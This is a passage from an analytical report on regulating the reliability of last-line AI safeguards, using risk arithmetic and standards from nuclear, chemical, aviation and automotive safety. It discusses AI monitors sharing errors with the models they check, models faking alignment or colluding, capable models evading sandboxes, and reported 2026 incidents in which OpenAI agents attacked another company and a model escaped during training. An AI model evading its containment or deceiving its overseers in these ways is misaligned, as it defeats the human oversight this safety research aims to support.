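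Redundancy still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but not those that programs shared. Redundancy helps a chain of barriers more than it helps a vote, because harm occurs only if every barrier on the path fails, but a chain doesn't remove shared mistakes either.

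### Varying difficulty

People who never communicate can still fail together because some problems are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

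**P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.**

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than they would under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time. This is slightly more than the expected 25% because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

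The effect is small for coins but can be very large for rare failures. In another of their invented examples, every programmer handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and only 10% get even the hardest inputs wrong. The average program fails about twice in 10,000 cases. When one program fails, a second fails on the same input about 3% of the time, roughly 145 times its ordinary rate. Five programs voting together would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if they failed independently.

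The same reasoning applies to an AI system if x is a situation rather than an input to a program. The last barrier faces only the situations that have already defeated training and monitoring, and these may well be harder than average.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) extends the formula to safeguards of different kinds, for which different situations may be hard. The variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the difficulty for one safeguard rises and falls with the difficulty for the other. If the last barrier is strongest where the earlier safeguards are weakest, the covariance is negative and the combination fails less often than it would if the safeguards were independent. Ghanem also proposes measuring dependence as a ratio. Adapted to barriers, this is the barrier's failure rate after an upstream failure divided by its overall failure rate. A ratio of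 1 means independence. The ratio is 10.8 in the beta-factor example and over 1,000 when the Irvine program is the barrier behind the Virginia program.

### Fukushima

A single event can strain every safeguard at once. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Emergency generators started, but a tsunami then flooded most of them, along with the panels that distributed their electricity, and three reactor cores melted. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry, but their panels flooded, so their different design did not help.

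The loss of power also left operators without many of their instruments and made it much harder to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment. The flood raised f by causing core damage, and it raised q by weakening the defence meant to cope with that damage. NUREG-1150's higher estimate of early containment failure at Grand Gulf after a prolonged loss of power reflects a similar effect. A single q averaged over all accidents hides this effect.

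### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another. This works best when the two models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

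Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. They also found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after controlling for company and underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. This trend complicates AI oversight, because people will most want to rely on a second model when the first has become too capable for them to check.

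Forecasting gives a more extreme case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by models from three companies on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The correlations among human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their predictions reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were uncorrelated.

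None of these figures is a value of q. Answering exam questions and making forecasts differ greatly from spotting an attempted theft, and the 60% counts only cases in which both models erred. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing oversight when they used one model to grade other models' answers. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A monitor or output filter built from a model similar to the one it checks could fail in the same way.

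The isolation around a sandbox is usually ordinary software, but it may still have this problem because AI models now write and test much of that software. Ghanem is concerned that models from the same family may leave a flaw in the code, overlook it in review and fail to test for it. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this across writing, review and testing. For programs alone, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides a way to calculate how much of the expected benefit of redundancy is achieved. According to Ghanem, groups of five AI-written programs achieved less than half of it.

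Training methods also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned or a sudden jump in capability. Three of the cheapest techniques to adopt are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two, which use AI feedback, are also vulnerable to collusion between models. Six of the seven techniques depended on the model generalising safely from its training to new situations.

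The proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it. In debate, models argue against each other before a human judge. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining debate with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because the two techniques have mostly different weaknesses.

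The comparison rests on the two authors' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and containment. If it is broadly right, a developer that stacks several of the usual training methods has less protection than one would expect from the number of methods, and f is higher than simple multiplication would give. Demands on the last barrier are then more frequent, and whether they are also harder to withstand depends on why the training failed.

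### Capability as a shared cause

Capability is the shared cause with no close parallel in a reactor. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests and hiding its intentions, which raises f. It may also be better at finding weaknesses in its sandbox, which raises q. Dung and Mai include very high capability among their conditions for failure, because people may no longer be able to judge such a model's output. Their analysis covers alignment techniques, though, so extending it to sandboxes is an inference. No published series of measurements shows how q changes from one generation of models to the next.

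The following numbers are invented. A developer runs ten models in identical sandboxes. For each of the nine ordinary models, training and monitoring fail together once every 1,000 years, and the sandbox fails in 1% of those cases. For the tenth, which is much more capable, training and monitoring fail together once every ten years, and the sandbox fails in half of those cases.

An assessor who tests the sandbox against every model and averages the results finds a failure probability of 5.9%, which meets a limit of 10%. But the capable model produces about 92% of the demands, and the sandbox fails on 46% of all demands. The tests were accurate for every model, but the average understated the failure probability by a factor of almost eight because it gave each model equal weight. A requirement on q would therefore have to apply to each combination of model and barrier.

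Capability can also help the defence. When a developer tests its containment with its own strongest models, as OpenAI did, a similar model inside the sandbox may miss the same weaknesses that the testing model missed, although the next, more capable model may find them. Some upstream failures also have little to do with capability. An agent that does harm because it misunderstands its task is not trying to escape, so a sandbox may stop it as reliably as it stops ordinary programs.

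### Containment failures at OpenAI in 2026

In the July attack on Hugging Face, training and isolation failed together. Training should have made OpenAI's agents unwilling to attack another company, and isolation should have stopped them if they tried.

The September escape by a model still in training shows how the stage of development can be a shared cause. Before safety training is finished, f is likely to be high. The model may also be the company's most capable so far, running in a sandbox that has never held one as capable. The developer therefore knows least about q when demands are most likely.

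Neither incident provides an estimate of q. That would also require knowing how often isolation held against models whose training had failed, and blocked attempts attract much less attention than escapes. The incidents do show that isolation cannot be relied on to hold whenever training fails.

### The effect on the case for a separate requirement

Dependence between safeguards strengthens the case for a requirement on q. The sandbox in the beta-factor example and the Irvine program would both have met a limit on how often a barrier fails in general, even though both fail much more often when they are needed. A conditional limit requires the developer to investigate what else goes wrong when training and monitoring fail.

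A rationalist could accept this and still reject a fixed q*, because the q in f × q is already conditional, so a developer who calculates the total risk correctly has allowed for dependence. This is true, but the calculation is easy to get wrong. Separate teams may each report an accurate failure rate for their own safeguard, and someone may then multiply the rates as if the safeguards failed independently. A requirement on q at least makes one of those teams responsible for the conditional figure.

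Dependence also weakens the case, because the last barrier is less valuable if an unforeseen cause can defeat it along with the other safeguards. A barrier with q = 0.01 brought Design B's risk down to about the target, despite a 1% chance that f was really 0.1 a year. That calculation assumed that whatever made f wrong did not affect the barrier. Suppose instead that the developer underestimated the model's capability, and that the barrier fails half the time against the more capable model. The risk is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 50 times the target.

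Human barriers have the same weakness. An engineer who approves an agent's actions after reading a monitor's all-clear may repeat the monitor's mistakes. Ghanem argues that a person's independence from a machine has to be protected, and cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's answer if they form their own judgement before seeing it.

### Requiring diversity

A regulator could address shared causes of failure by requiring the last barrier to differ from the safeguards before it. For example, it might prohibit a shutdown system from depending on the model it has to stop, or on any account that the model's agents can use. An inspector could check this requirement by reviewing the design.

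It is hard to decide which differences count. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common, including training data, underlying model, software tools and the specification they work from. Buying the monitor from another company addresses only one of these and part of another. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection between them, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

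Using a different kind of safeguard is more promising. A program that blocks every address not on an approved list does not depend on a language model's judgment of what looks suspicious. According to Ghanem, such tools provide independent protection against the faults they were written to catch but are useless against any others. Ghanem also argues that if an attacker has compromised the models on which all the other checks run, the only control that still works is a way to halt the system from outside.

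A diversity rule alone could still allow a poor barrier. A barrier that fails 30% of the time, independently of everything before it, would satisfy the rule, although its q of 0.3 is much worse than the 0.108 of the sandbox in the beta-factor example. A numerical limit on q would rule it out. But testers can measure q only for upstream failures they can imagine and reproduce, so the measurement may miss the shared causes that matter.

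For shared causes, a diversity rule would probably do more at present than a numerical requirement. Eslamimehr's bound partly supports this, because once the probability of a shared cause exceeds the target, making individual layers more reliable cannot bring the bound below the target. A numerical requirement would still be needed to exclude barriers that are different but weak.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers do not rely on separate development to produce diversity by chance. They look for causes that could disable several components and change the design to remove those causes. An AI developer could do the same by listing what could make each upstream safeguard fail and whether the last barrier would survive it. At Fukushima, such a list would have had to include the electrical panels as well as the generators.

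## Deriving the requirement from the overall target instead

A regulator can derive the limit on the last barrier's probability of failure per demand, q, from the aggregate target T and the frequency of demands f, as q ≤ T/f, instead of picking a number in advance. The barrier then has to be more reliable where demands are frequent than where they are rare. Chemical plants and fuel depots have long set the performance of their automatic safety systems this way. Supporters of this approach can fairly ask what a fixed number would add.

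### Layer-of-protection analysis

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) traces the usual method, layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), to work in the 1990s by Dow Chemical, other companies and the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Analysts take one accident, such as an overfilled tank, and estimate how often something starts it. They multiply that frequency by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the target. The remaining gap determines the performance required of the last layer, usually an automatic system that closes a valve or stops a pump.

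Suppose that a fault which could start the accident occurs once every ten years, and that two earlier layers each fail one time in ten. Demands on the last layer then arrive at a rate of f = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ a year. With a target of 10⁻⁵ a year,

**q ≤ 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 0.01.**

A fixed limit of 0.1 would not help here, because a barrier that barely met it would leave the plant at ten times its target.

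The bands of failure probability in IEC 61511 are called safety integrity levels, or SILs. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses the same levels. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the bands for systems that act on demand. The last column of the table shows which demand rates would require each level if T were 10⁻⁵ a year.

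| Level | Permitted failure probability (q) | Demands per year (f) that call for it |
|---|---|---|
| No SIL | 0.1 or more | 10⁻⁴ or fewer |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 up to 0.1 | Above 10⁻⁴, up to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 up to 0.01 | Above 10⁻³, up to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³ | Above 10⁻², up to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 0.1, up to 1 |

The barrier in the example, with q at 0.01, is at the strict end of SIL 1, so a designer who wanted any margin would specify SIL 2. A fixed limit of 0.1 would require roughly SIL 1 even where the calculation from this target calls for no rated system. That could affect a lot of equipment. On a typical offshore gas platform, Foord and colleagues found that 281 of 300 safety functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

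The method also shows when a design relies too heavily on the last layer. Foord and colleagues treat a result of SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a reason to check the rest of the design and as a sign of "a serious need for redesign". Design C, which had no upstream safeguards and relied on an almost perfect sandbox, would trigger this warning but would pass a fixed limit on q.

One of their cases concerns a jet of burning gas from a pipeline. The analysts estimated that such a fire would escalate and reach people about once in 26,000 years if nobody could isolate the pipeline. Their target was once in 10 million years, so the isolation system had to cut the risk by a factor of 385, which is SIL 2. A single valve was not reliable enough, but a separate manual valve as a backup would make SIL 2 achievable. The designers could see from the calculation how much more protection to add, which they could not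 have learned from a general rule about last barriers.

The derivation has to cover every cause of the accident, however. Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an example based on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, which followed the overfilling of a petrol tank. He considers five ways to overfill a tank, including a stuck level gauge and a mistake about which tank to fill. Considered separately, four of them require a SIL 1 system and the fifth requires none, and the strictest requirement is q ≤ 0.0167. But the five frequencies add up to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so meeting a target of 10⁻⁷ requires q ≤ 0.00456, which is SIL 2. If a company designed for only the worst single cause, its accident frequency would be about 3.7 times the target.

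### When a layer counts as independent

The multiplication is valid only if each layer's failure probability holds when the others have failed. After Buncefield, specialists from industry and the regulator wrote rules for claiming this, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A layer earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is effective. It can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer.
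- It is independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other layer.
- It is auditable, so that people can keep checking that it still works as intended.

In the simplest form of LOPA, a layer that shares a sensor, a valve or a person with another layer gets no separate credit. If a tank overfills because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that relies on the same gauge gets no credit, so Chambers gives it a failure probability of 1 in the row of his calculation for that fault. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not claim separate credit for a monitor that alerts an engineer and a shutdown button that the same engineer has to press.

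A more detailed analysis may accept "sufficient" independence, but the company then has to examine how each part could fail. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a clause from the British edition of IEC 61511 on devices whose failure could both create a demand on the safety system and disable it. Under that clause, the control system and the safety system may not share such a device unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

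The rules also cap the risk reduction anyone can claim for a layer that does not comply with IEC 61511. The cap is tenfold for an automatic trip, and also for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system. These caps are fixed numbers in a method that is supposed to derive everything from the target, and they make the method considerably stricter.

No one has written such rules for AI. If such rules credited training and monitoring with at most a tenfold reduction each, ten opportunities a year would give f = 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a target of 10⁻⁵ would require q ≤ 10⁻⁴. Design B, which has no working last barrier, would miss the target by a factor of 10,000, so the overall target would rule it out without a separate requirement. Design A would also fail, because its sandbox lets through one demand in 1,000. If the sandbox were also uncertified and received only a tenfold credit,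 the assessed risk would be one incident a century, a thousand times the target.

The weakness of the derived approach is that mistakes in the inputs carry over into the requirement. HSE reviewed early LOPA studies of tank overfilling and found overoptimistic human error rates, human checks counted twice, and no allowance for common-cause failure. Even generic data leaves analysts a wide choice of values. A table in the standard LOPA textbook, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists failure probabilities for relief valves from one in ten to one in 100,000, and uses one in 100 for screening.

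Chambers's example also includes a factor of 0.03 for calm weather, because the Buncefield vapour cloud formed on a still night. The post-Buncefield guidance states that it is uncertain which weather conditions such an explosion needs. Without that factor, the required q would be 33 times lower, falling from 0.00456 to about 0.00014, which is SIL 3. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* describes the results of basic LOPA as order-of-magnitude estimates, and adjacent SILs differ by one order of magnitude.

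### What a fixed limit costs

Supporters of the derived approach object that a fixed limit can make a company spend more for the same estimated safety. Suppose a system has f = 10⁻³ and q = 0.2, so its risk is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and the target is 10⁻⁵. The company has to cut the risk by a factor of 20. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in f costs 1 unit and each tenfold cut in q costs 4, with the cost of other cuts proportional to the logarithm of the reduction factor.

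The cheapest plan only reduces f and costs log₁₀ 20, or 1.3 units. With q* = 0.1, the company must first halve q, which costs 4 × log₁₀ 2, or 1.2 units, and then cut f tenfold, which costs 1 unit. The total is 2.2 units, almost 70% more than the cheapest plan. The table also includes a third plan, which spends the same 2.2 units entirely on f.

| Plan | f | q | Estimated risk per year | Cost | Risk if f is really 0.1 |
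|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| With q* = 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| All 2.2 units on f | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 | 0.02 |

Spending the extra 0.9 units doesn't reduce risk if the company has underestimated f by the same factor in both of the first two plans. If its estimates are ten times too low, for example, both plans have a risk of 10⁻⁴. The extra spending does reduce risk if training and monitoring might hardly work at all, because f would then be equally high whatever the company spent on them. With a 1% chance that f is really 0.1 a year, the cheapest plan has a risk of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the plan with the fixed limit about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

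Nearly halving the risk may well be worth 0.9 units, but a company with 2.2 units to spend could also choose the third plan, whose estimated risk is eight times lower. The fixed-limit plan does better than the third plan only if the chance that f is really 0.1 exceeds about one in 1,100. So anyone who defends the limit on grounds of cost has to assume that safety cases for AI are this badly wrong more often than that. This seems a modest assumption, given how little evidence supports very low estimates of f.

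The rationalist's earlier reply still holds, because meeting the target with the 1% chance included would require q to be below 0.01, which would cost more than 5 units.

The objection depends entirely on invented prices. Better barriers are expensive in process plants, where, according to Foord and colleagues, levels from SIL 2 upwards bring significant costs for redundant equipment, maintenance, more frequent testing and collecting performance data. Software may be different, since a developer can copy a well-made sandbox to thousands of machines, while nobody knows what a tenfold improvement in alignment would cost. If improving the barrier were cheaper than improving alignment, the aggregate target alone would lead the company to improve the barrier, and the fixed limit would add no cost.

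### A safer design that fails the limit

A limit on an average can also rule out an improvement. Suppose a system can suffer two types of accident. Type 1 happens 9 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and the last barrier fails in 5% of cases. Type 2 happens 10⁻⁶ times a year, and the barrier fails in 55% of cases. For an AI agent, type 1 might be a misunderstood task and type 2 a deliberate attempt to escape the sandbox.

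| | Type 1 per year | Type 2 per year | Releases per year | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 |
| Nine-tenths of type 1 prevented | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 |
| Type 1 doubled | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |

The original design just meets a limit of 0.1. If better training then prevents nine-tenths of the type 1 accidents, releases fall by about 40%, but the remaining accidents are mostly of the type that the barrier handles badly. The average q rises to 0.31, so the safer design fails. In the third row, type 1 accidents double, which makes the system more dangerous but lowers the average q. The nuclear industry's steering committee had a similar concern when it warned that an explicit probability for containment could distort a design.

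The arithmetic is right, and it makes an average limit on q hard to defend. The example also shows a weakness in the original design, whose barrier fails more than half the time against type 2. Cutting that failure rate to 10%, with type 1 unchanged, would reduce releases to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, slightly lower than the improvement in training achieved. A regulator who cares about the barrier has good reason to want that change, but would need a better rule than an average limit on q to get it.

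### Safety devices that create hazards

In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and sociologist Elizabeth Nichols argued in 1987 that a new safety device can make a plant more dangerous. Designers had protected reactor pipes against earthquakes with snubbers, devices that anchor the pipes to the building. An inspector told Wildavsky and Nichols that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. The snubbers could themselves fail, got in the way of inspections and made the piping rigid, which put it under more stress in ordinary operation.

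Some of their examples concern the last barrier itself. Filling a containment with nitrogen stops hydrogen from burning in an accident, but workers who go in need breathing apparatus in a hot, cramped space, which gives managers a reason to inspect less often. Automatic shutdown is also a safeguard, but each shutdown subjects the reactor to rapid changes in temperature and pressure, so a system that shuts down at every slight deviation gradually wears the reactor out.

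Testing has the same problem. For a device tested at regular intervals, Foord and colleagues give a simple formula in which q is the test interval divided by twice the average time to failure. A valve that fails on average once in 50 years has a q of 0.01 if it is tested every year and 0.0025 if it is tested every three months. Testing more often therefore makes a limit on q easier to meet, but the tests can add risks of their own. The NRC's staff decided against one proposed test of emergency diesel generators in Florida because running them without a load could damage them. At Chernobyl, operators disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems to carry out a test of emergency power.

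The objection is serious for systems with a low f. Design B has an estimated f of 10⁻⁵, so a barrier with q = 0.1 would prevent 9 × 10⁻⁶ incidents a year. It would do more harm than good if it caused an equally serious incident more than once in about 110,000 years. A shutdown system with authority over every machine in a company could easily be that dangerous, since an intruder might take control of it, or it might stop something that people depend on. If there is a 1% chance that f is really 0.1, the barrier prevents about 9 × 10⁻⁴ incidents a year on average, and the company could tolerate it causing one about every 1,100 years. Doubt about f therefore raises the tolerable rate of incidents caused by the barrier about a hundredfold, but doesn't remove the objection.

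Nichols and Wildavsky objected mainly to regulators who specified everything down to the number of turns of a screw, and they wanted more general performance standards. A limit on q is a performance standard, but it applies to one part of the system, and they cared about the safety of the whole. The sensible reply is to keep the aggregate target alongside the limit and to count any incidents the barrier causes toward the total. A barrier that created more risk than it removed would then use up the developer's own risk allowance.

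### Neglect of prevention

People may take less care over prevention once a certified barrier is in place. The aggregate target limits this somewhat, because it caps how high f can rise for a given barrier, but the cap works only if someone notices f rising.

People who run fuel depots have seen how this can happen. Many tanks have monitoring aids that warn of a stuck gauge or an unexpected movement of fuel. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* tells analysts to check whether operators have come to rely on these aids to decide when to act. An operator is supposed to stop the transfer at the right level, with an alarm as backup. If the operator waits for the alarm on each of 50 transfers a year, demands on the alarm rise from perhaps one every ten years to 50 a year, and an alarm that fails one time in ten will fail about five times a year. Something similar could happen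 at an AI company if staff stopped reading an agent's plans because they expected the sandbox to catch anything serious.

This is a good reason to record every demand on the last barrier and to treat an increase as a problem even if the barrier held each time. It is a weaker argument against a fixed limit in particular, because under a derived requirement a company with a better barrier may also let f rise, and it has calculated exactly how far. Both approaches need a check on prevention, such as the one aviation has.

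### How other industries combine the two approaches

Large passenger aircraft must meet both an aggregate target and several fixed rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, requires that a failure condition that would kill several people be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. When it proposed the rule, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of events that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so losing two systems to one cause counts as a single failure.

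The rule also covers latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, such as a backup that has been dead for weeks when the main system fails. If two failures could together cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical and must meet two fixed limits. With the hidden failure present, the remaining failures that would cause the catastrophe must have a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The combined probability of the hidden failures that could pair with any given active failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

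If the active failure is a breakdown of the main system and the hidden one is a dead backup, these limits work like a cap on f and a cap on q. If the main system fails 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, the overall limit of 10⁻⁹ would allow the backup to be dead 1% of the time, but the fixed limit allows only 0.1%. If the main system fails 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, the overall limit is stricter, allowing 0.01%. The two limits on the backup are equal when the main system fails 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. The fixed limits matter most for manufacturers who claim that the main system hardly ever fails, just as the containment goal mattered most for reactors with very low estimates of core damage.

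A rule on jammed flight controls is even closer to a separate requirement. The manufacturer must assume that a jam has happened, however rare jams are. Any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must then have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less.

Evacuation equipment is perhaps the best precedent for AI. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation aids from the probability targets because too many different things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate its likelihood (f). Instead, it directly requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this last line of protection. Although the aircraft rules as a whole rest on better data than AI developers have, the FAA still considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

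Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which grades hazards from A to D. Its 2018 edition sets a target for the rate of dangerous hardware failures and two targets for coverage. The first coverage measure, the single-point fault metric, is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause the hazard directly, because they are harmless alone or a safety mechanism catches them. The second, the latent-fault metric, is the share of those faults that will not stay hidden.

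| Grade | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

One circuit in a grade D system might fail 5 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour and have no safety mechanism, so every failure is dangerous. Another might fail 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour but have a safety mechanism that catches 99% of the failures. Both produce 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, half the permitted rate. The first has a single-point fault metric of zero and fails the standard, while the second just reaches the required 99%. The first circuit corresponds to Design B and the second to Design A.

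IEC 61508 combines the approaches differently. It derives the required SIL from the risk, but the architectural constraints in its 2010 edition then limit which designs can qualify for that level. These constraints depend on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either harmless or detected. A complex device such as a microprocessor, with a safe failure fraction between 60% and 90% and no redundancy, can qualify only for SIL 1, even if its calculated failure probability is low enough for SIL 3. Adding a redundant channel raises the limit to SIL 2. A company can avoid the constraints if it has enough reliability data from actual use.

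The constraints limit how a company may justify its value of q, but they do not require a barrier where f is low. An AI regulator could apply similar constraints without setting any q*. For example, it could refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below 1 in 100 for a sandbox that depends on a single piece of isolation software.

### Repairing a fixed limit

A separate limit for each type of accident would remove the distortion. In the example, the barrier would pass for type 1 at 5% and fail for type 2 at 55%, and preventing type 1 accidents would change neither result. But the list of types is difficult to draw up. A developer could merge a hard type with an easy one to lower the average, while a regulator could divide the list so finely that some types had almost no evidence. For AI, a short list might separate mistakes, deliberate misbehaviour by the model, and control by an outsider.

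The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, a 2007 research project that did not become staff policy, also proposed limits event by event. Its curve allows frequent events only very small consequences and rarer events larger ones. This avoids averaging across accidents, but the limits loosen as f falls, so the curve needs a separate rule on defence in depth in case f is wrong.

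Another fix would be to waive the limit when f is very low. A waiver below 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year would allow the safer design in the distortion example, whose f is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, but it would also exempt the developers whose estimates are hardest to check. The FAA has a similar exemption with a better condition. Manufacturers do not have to eliminate a hidden failure or shorten the time it can stay hidden if the system would still meet the main requirements with that failure already present. Those requirements include the ban on catastrophe from a single failure. Under a comparable rule, the developer of Design B could omit a last barrier only by showing that no single cause could defeat both training and monitoring, which is much harder to claim than a low f.

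A limit could also tighten as uncertainty grows, similar to the reactor advisers' proposal to limit uncertainty itself. The regulator might replace f in the formula with a value that the developer is 95% confident f does not exceed. Suppose two developers both estimate f at 10⁻⁵. One is 95% confident that f is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ and so needs q ≤ 0.2, while the other is 95% confident only that f is below 10⁻² and so needs q ≤ 0.001. Unlike a flat limit of 0.1, this rule is strictest for the developers who know least about f. But, like the advisers' proposal, it relies on developers to report their own uncertainty.

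The regulator could avoid this by setting a floor under f, so that no developer gets credit for an upstream failure frequency below a stated value. Like a compulsory 1% allowance for error, such a floor acts as a fixed limit on q. Meeting both the aggregate target and q* is equivalent to meeting

**q ≤ T / (the larger of f and T/q*).**

With T = 10⁻⁵ and q* = 0.1, the floor is 10⁻⁴ a year. A rationalist who dislikes an unexplained 0.1 might accept the same rule if it were read as a judgement that nobody can yet show f to be lower than 10⁻⁴, since better evidence could then lower the floor. But present evidence might equally justify a higher floor. Under the fuel depots' caps on credit, for example, a system with ten opportunities a year and two uncertified upstream safeguards would have a floor of 0.1 a year, and its last barrier would be allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

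## Testing a sandbox or a shutdown system against a requirement

Nobody can check an aggregate target of 10⁻⁵ incidents a year by observation alone, because even 1,000 identical systems would have to run for about 300 years without an incident to support the figure with 95% confidence. A limit on q looks much easier to check. Testers do not have to wait for training and monitoring to fail, because they can create a demand themselves by putting a model in the sandbox and telling it to get out. The argument from incentives depends on this advantage.

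### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials, each a fair sample of the demands the barrier will really face, and the barrier holds every time. If its true failure probability were exactly q*, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − q*)ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

**(1 − q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q*).**

For q* = 0.1 the right-hand side is 28.4, so 29 trials are enough. For small q*, the required number of trials is close to 3/q*. Testers who want to allow for one failure have to plan a longer test from the start.

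| Limit on q | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A limit of 0.1 is therefore easy to test. Even if each trial lasts 72 hours, as in the sample requirement for a sandbox, 29 machines can complete the trials in three days.

At the 95% confidence level, a barrier exactly at the limit would pass only about one time in 20. A developer could exploit this by repeating the test and reporting the best result. A barrier with a failure probability of q = 0.1 has a 4.7% chance of surviving 29 trials, but if the developer runs the whole test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean pass is 62%. The regulator would therefore have to know about every test, including failed ones.

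A barrier that is only somewhat better than the limit will also usually fail the test. With q = 0.05, a barrier meets a limit of 0.1 but has only a 23% chance of passing all 29 trials. With q = 0.01 the chance is 75%, and Design A's sandbox, at 10⁻³, would pass 97% of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a barrier at least ten times better than the limit.

### The limits of reliability testing

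The number of trials becomes unmanageable when the limit is very low. Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through the problem for software that people's lives depend on, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ an hour, one machine would have to run for about 3 billion hours (over 340,000 years) without failing. They also considered combining several less reliable programs, but that only works if the programs fail independently, and they argued that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

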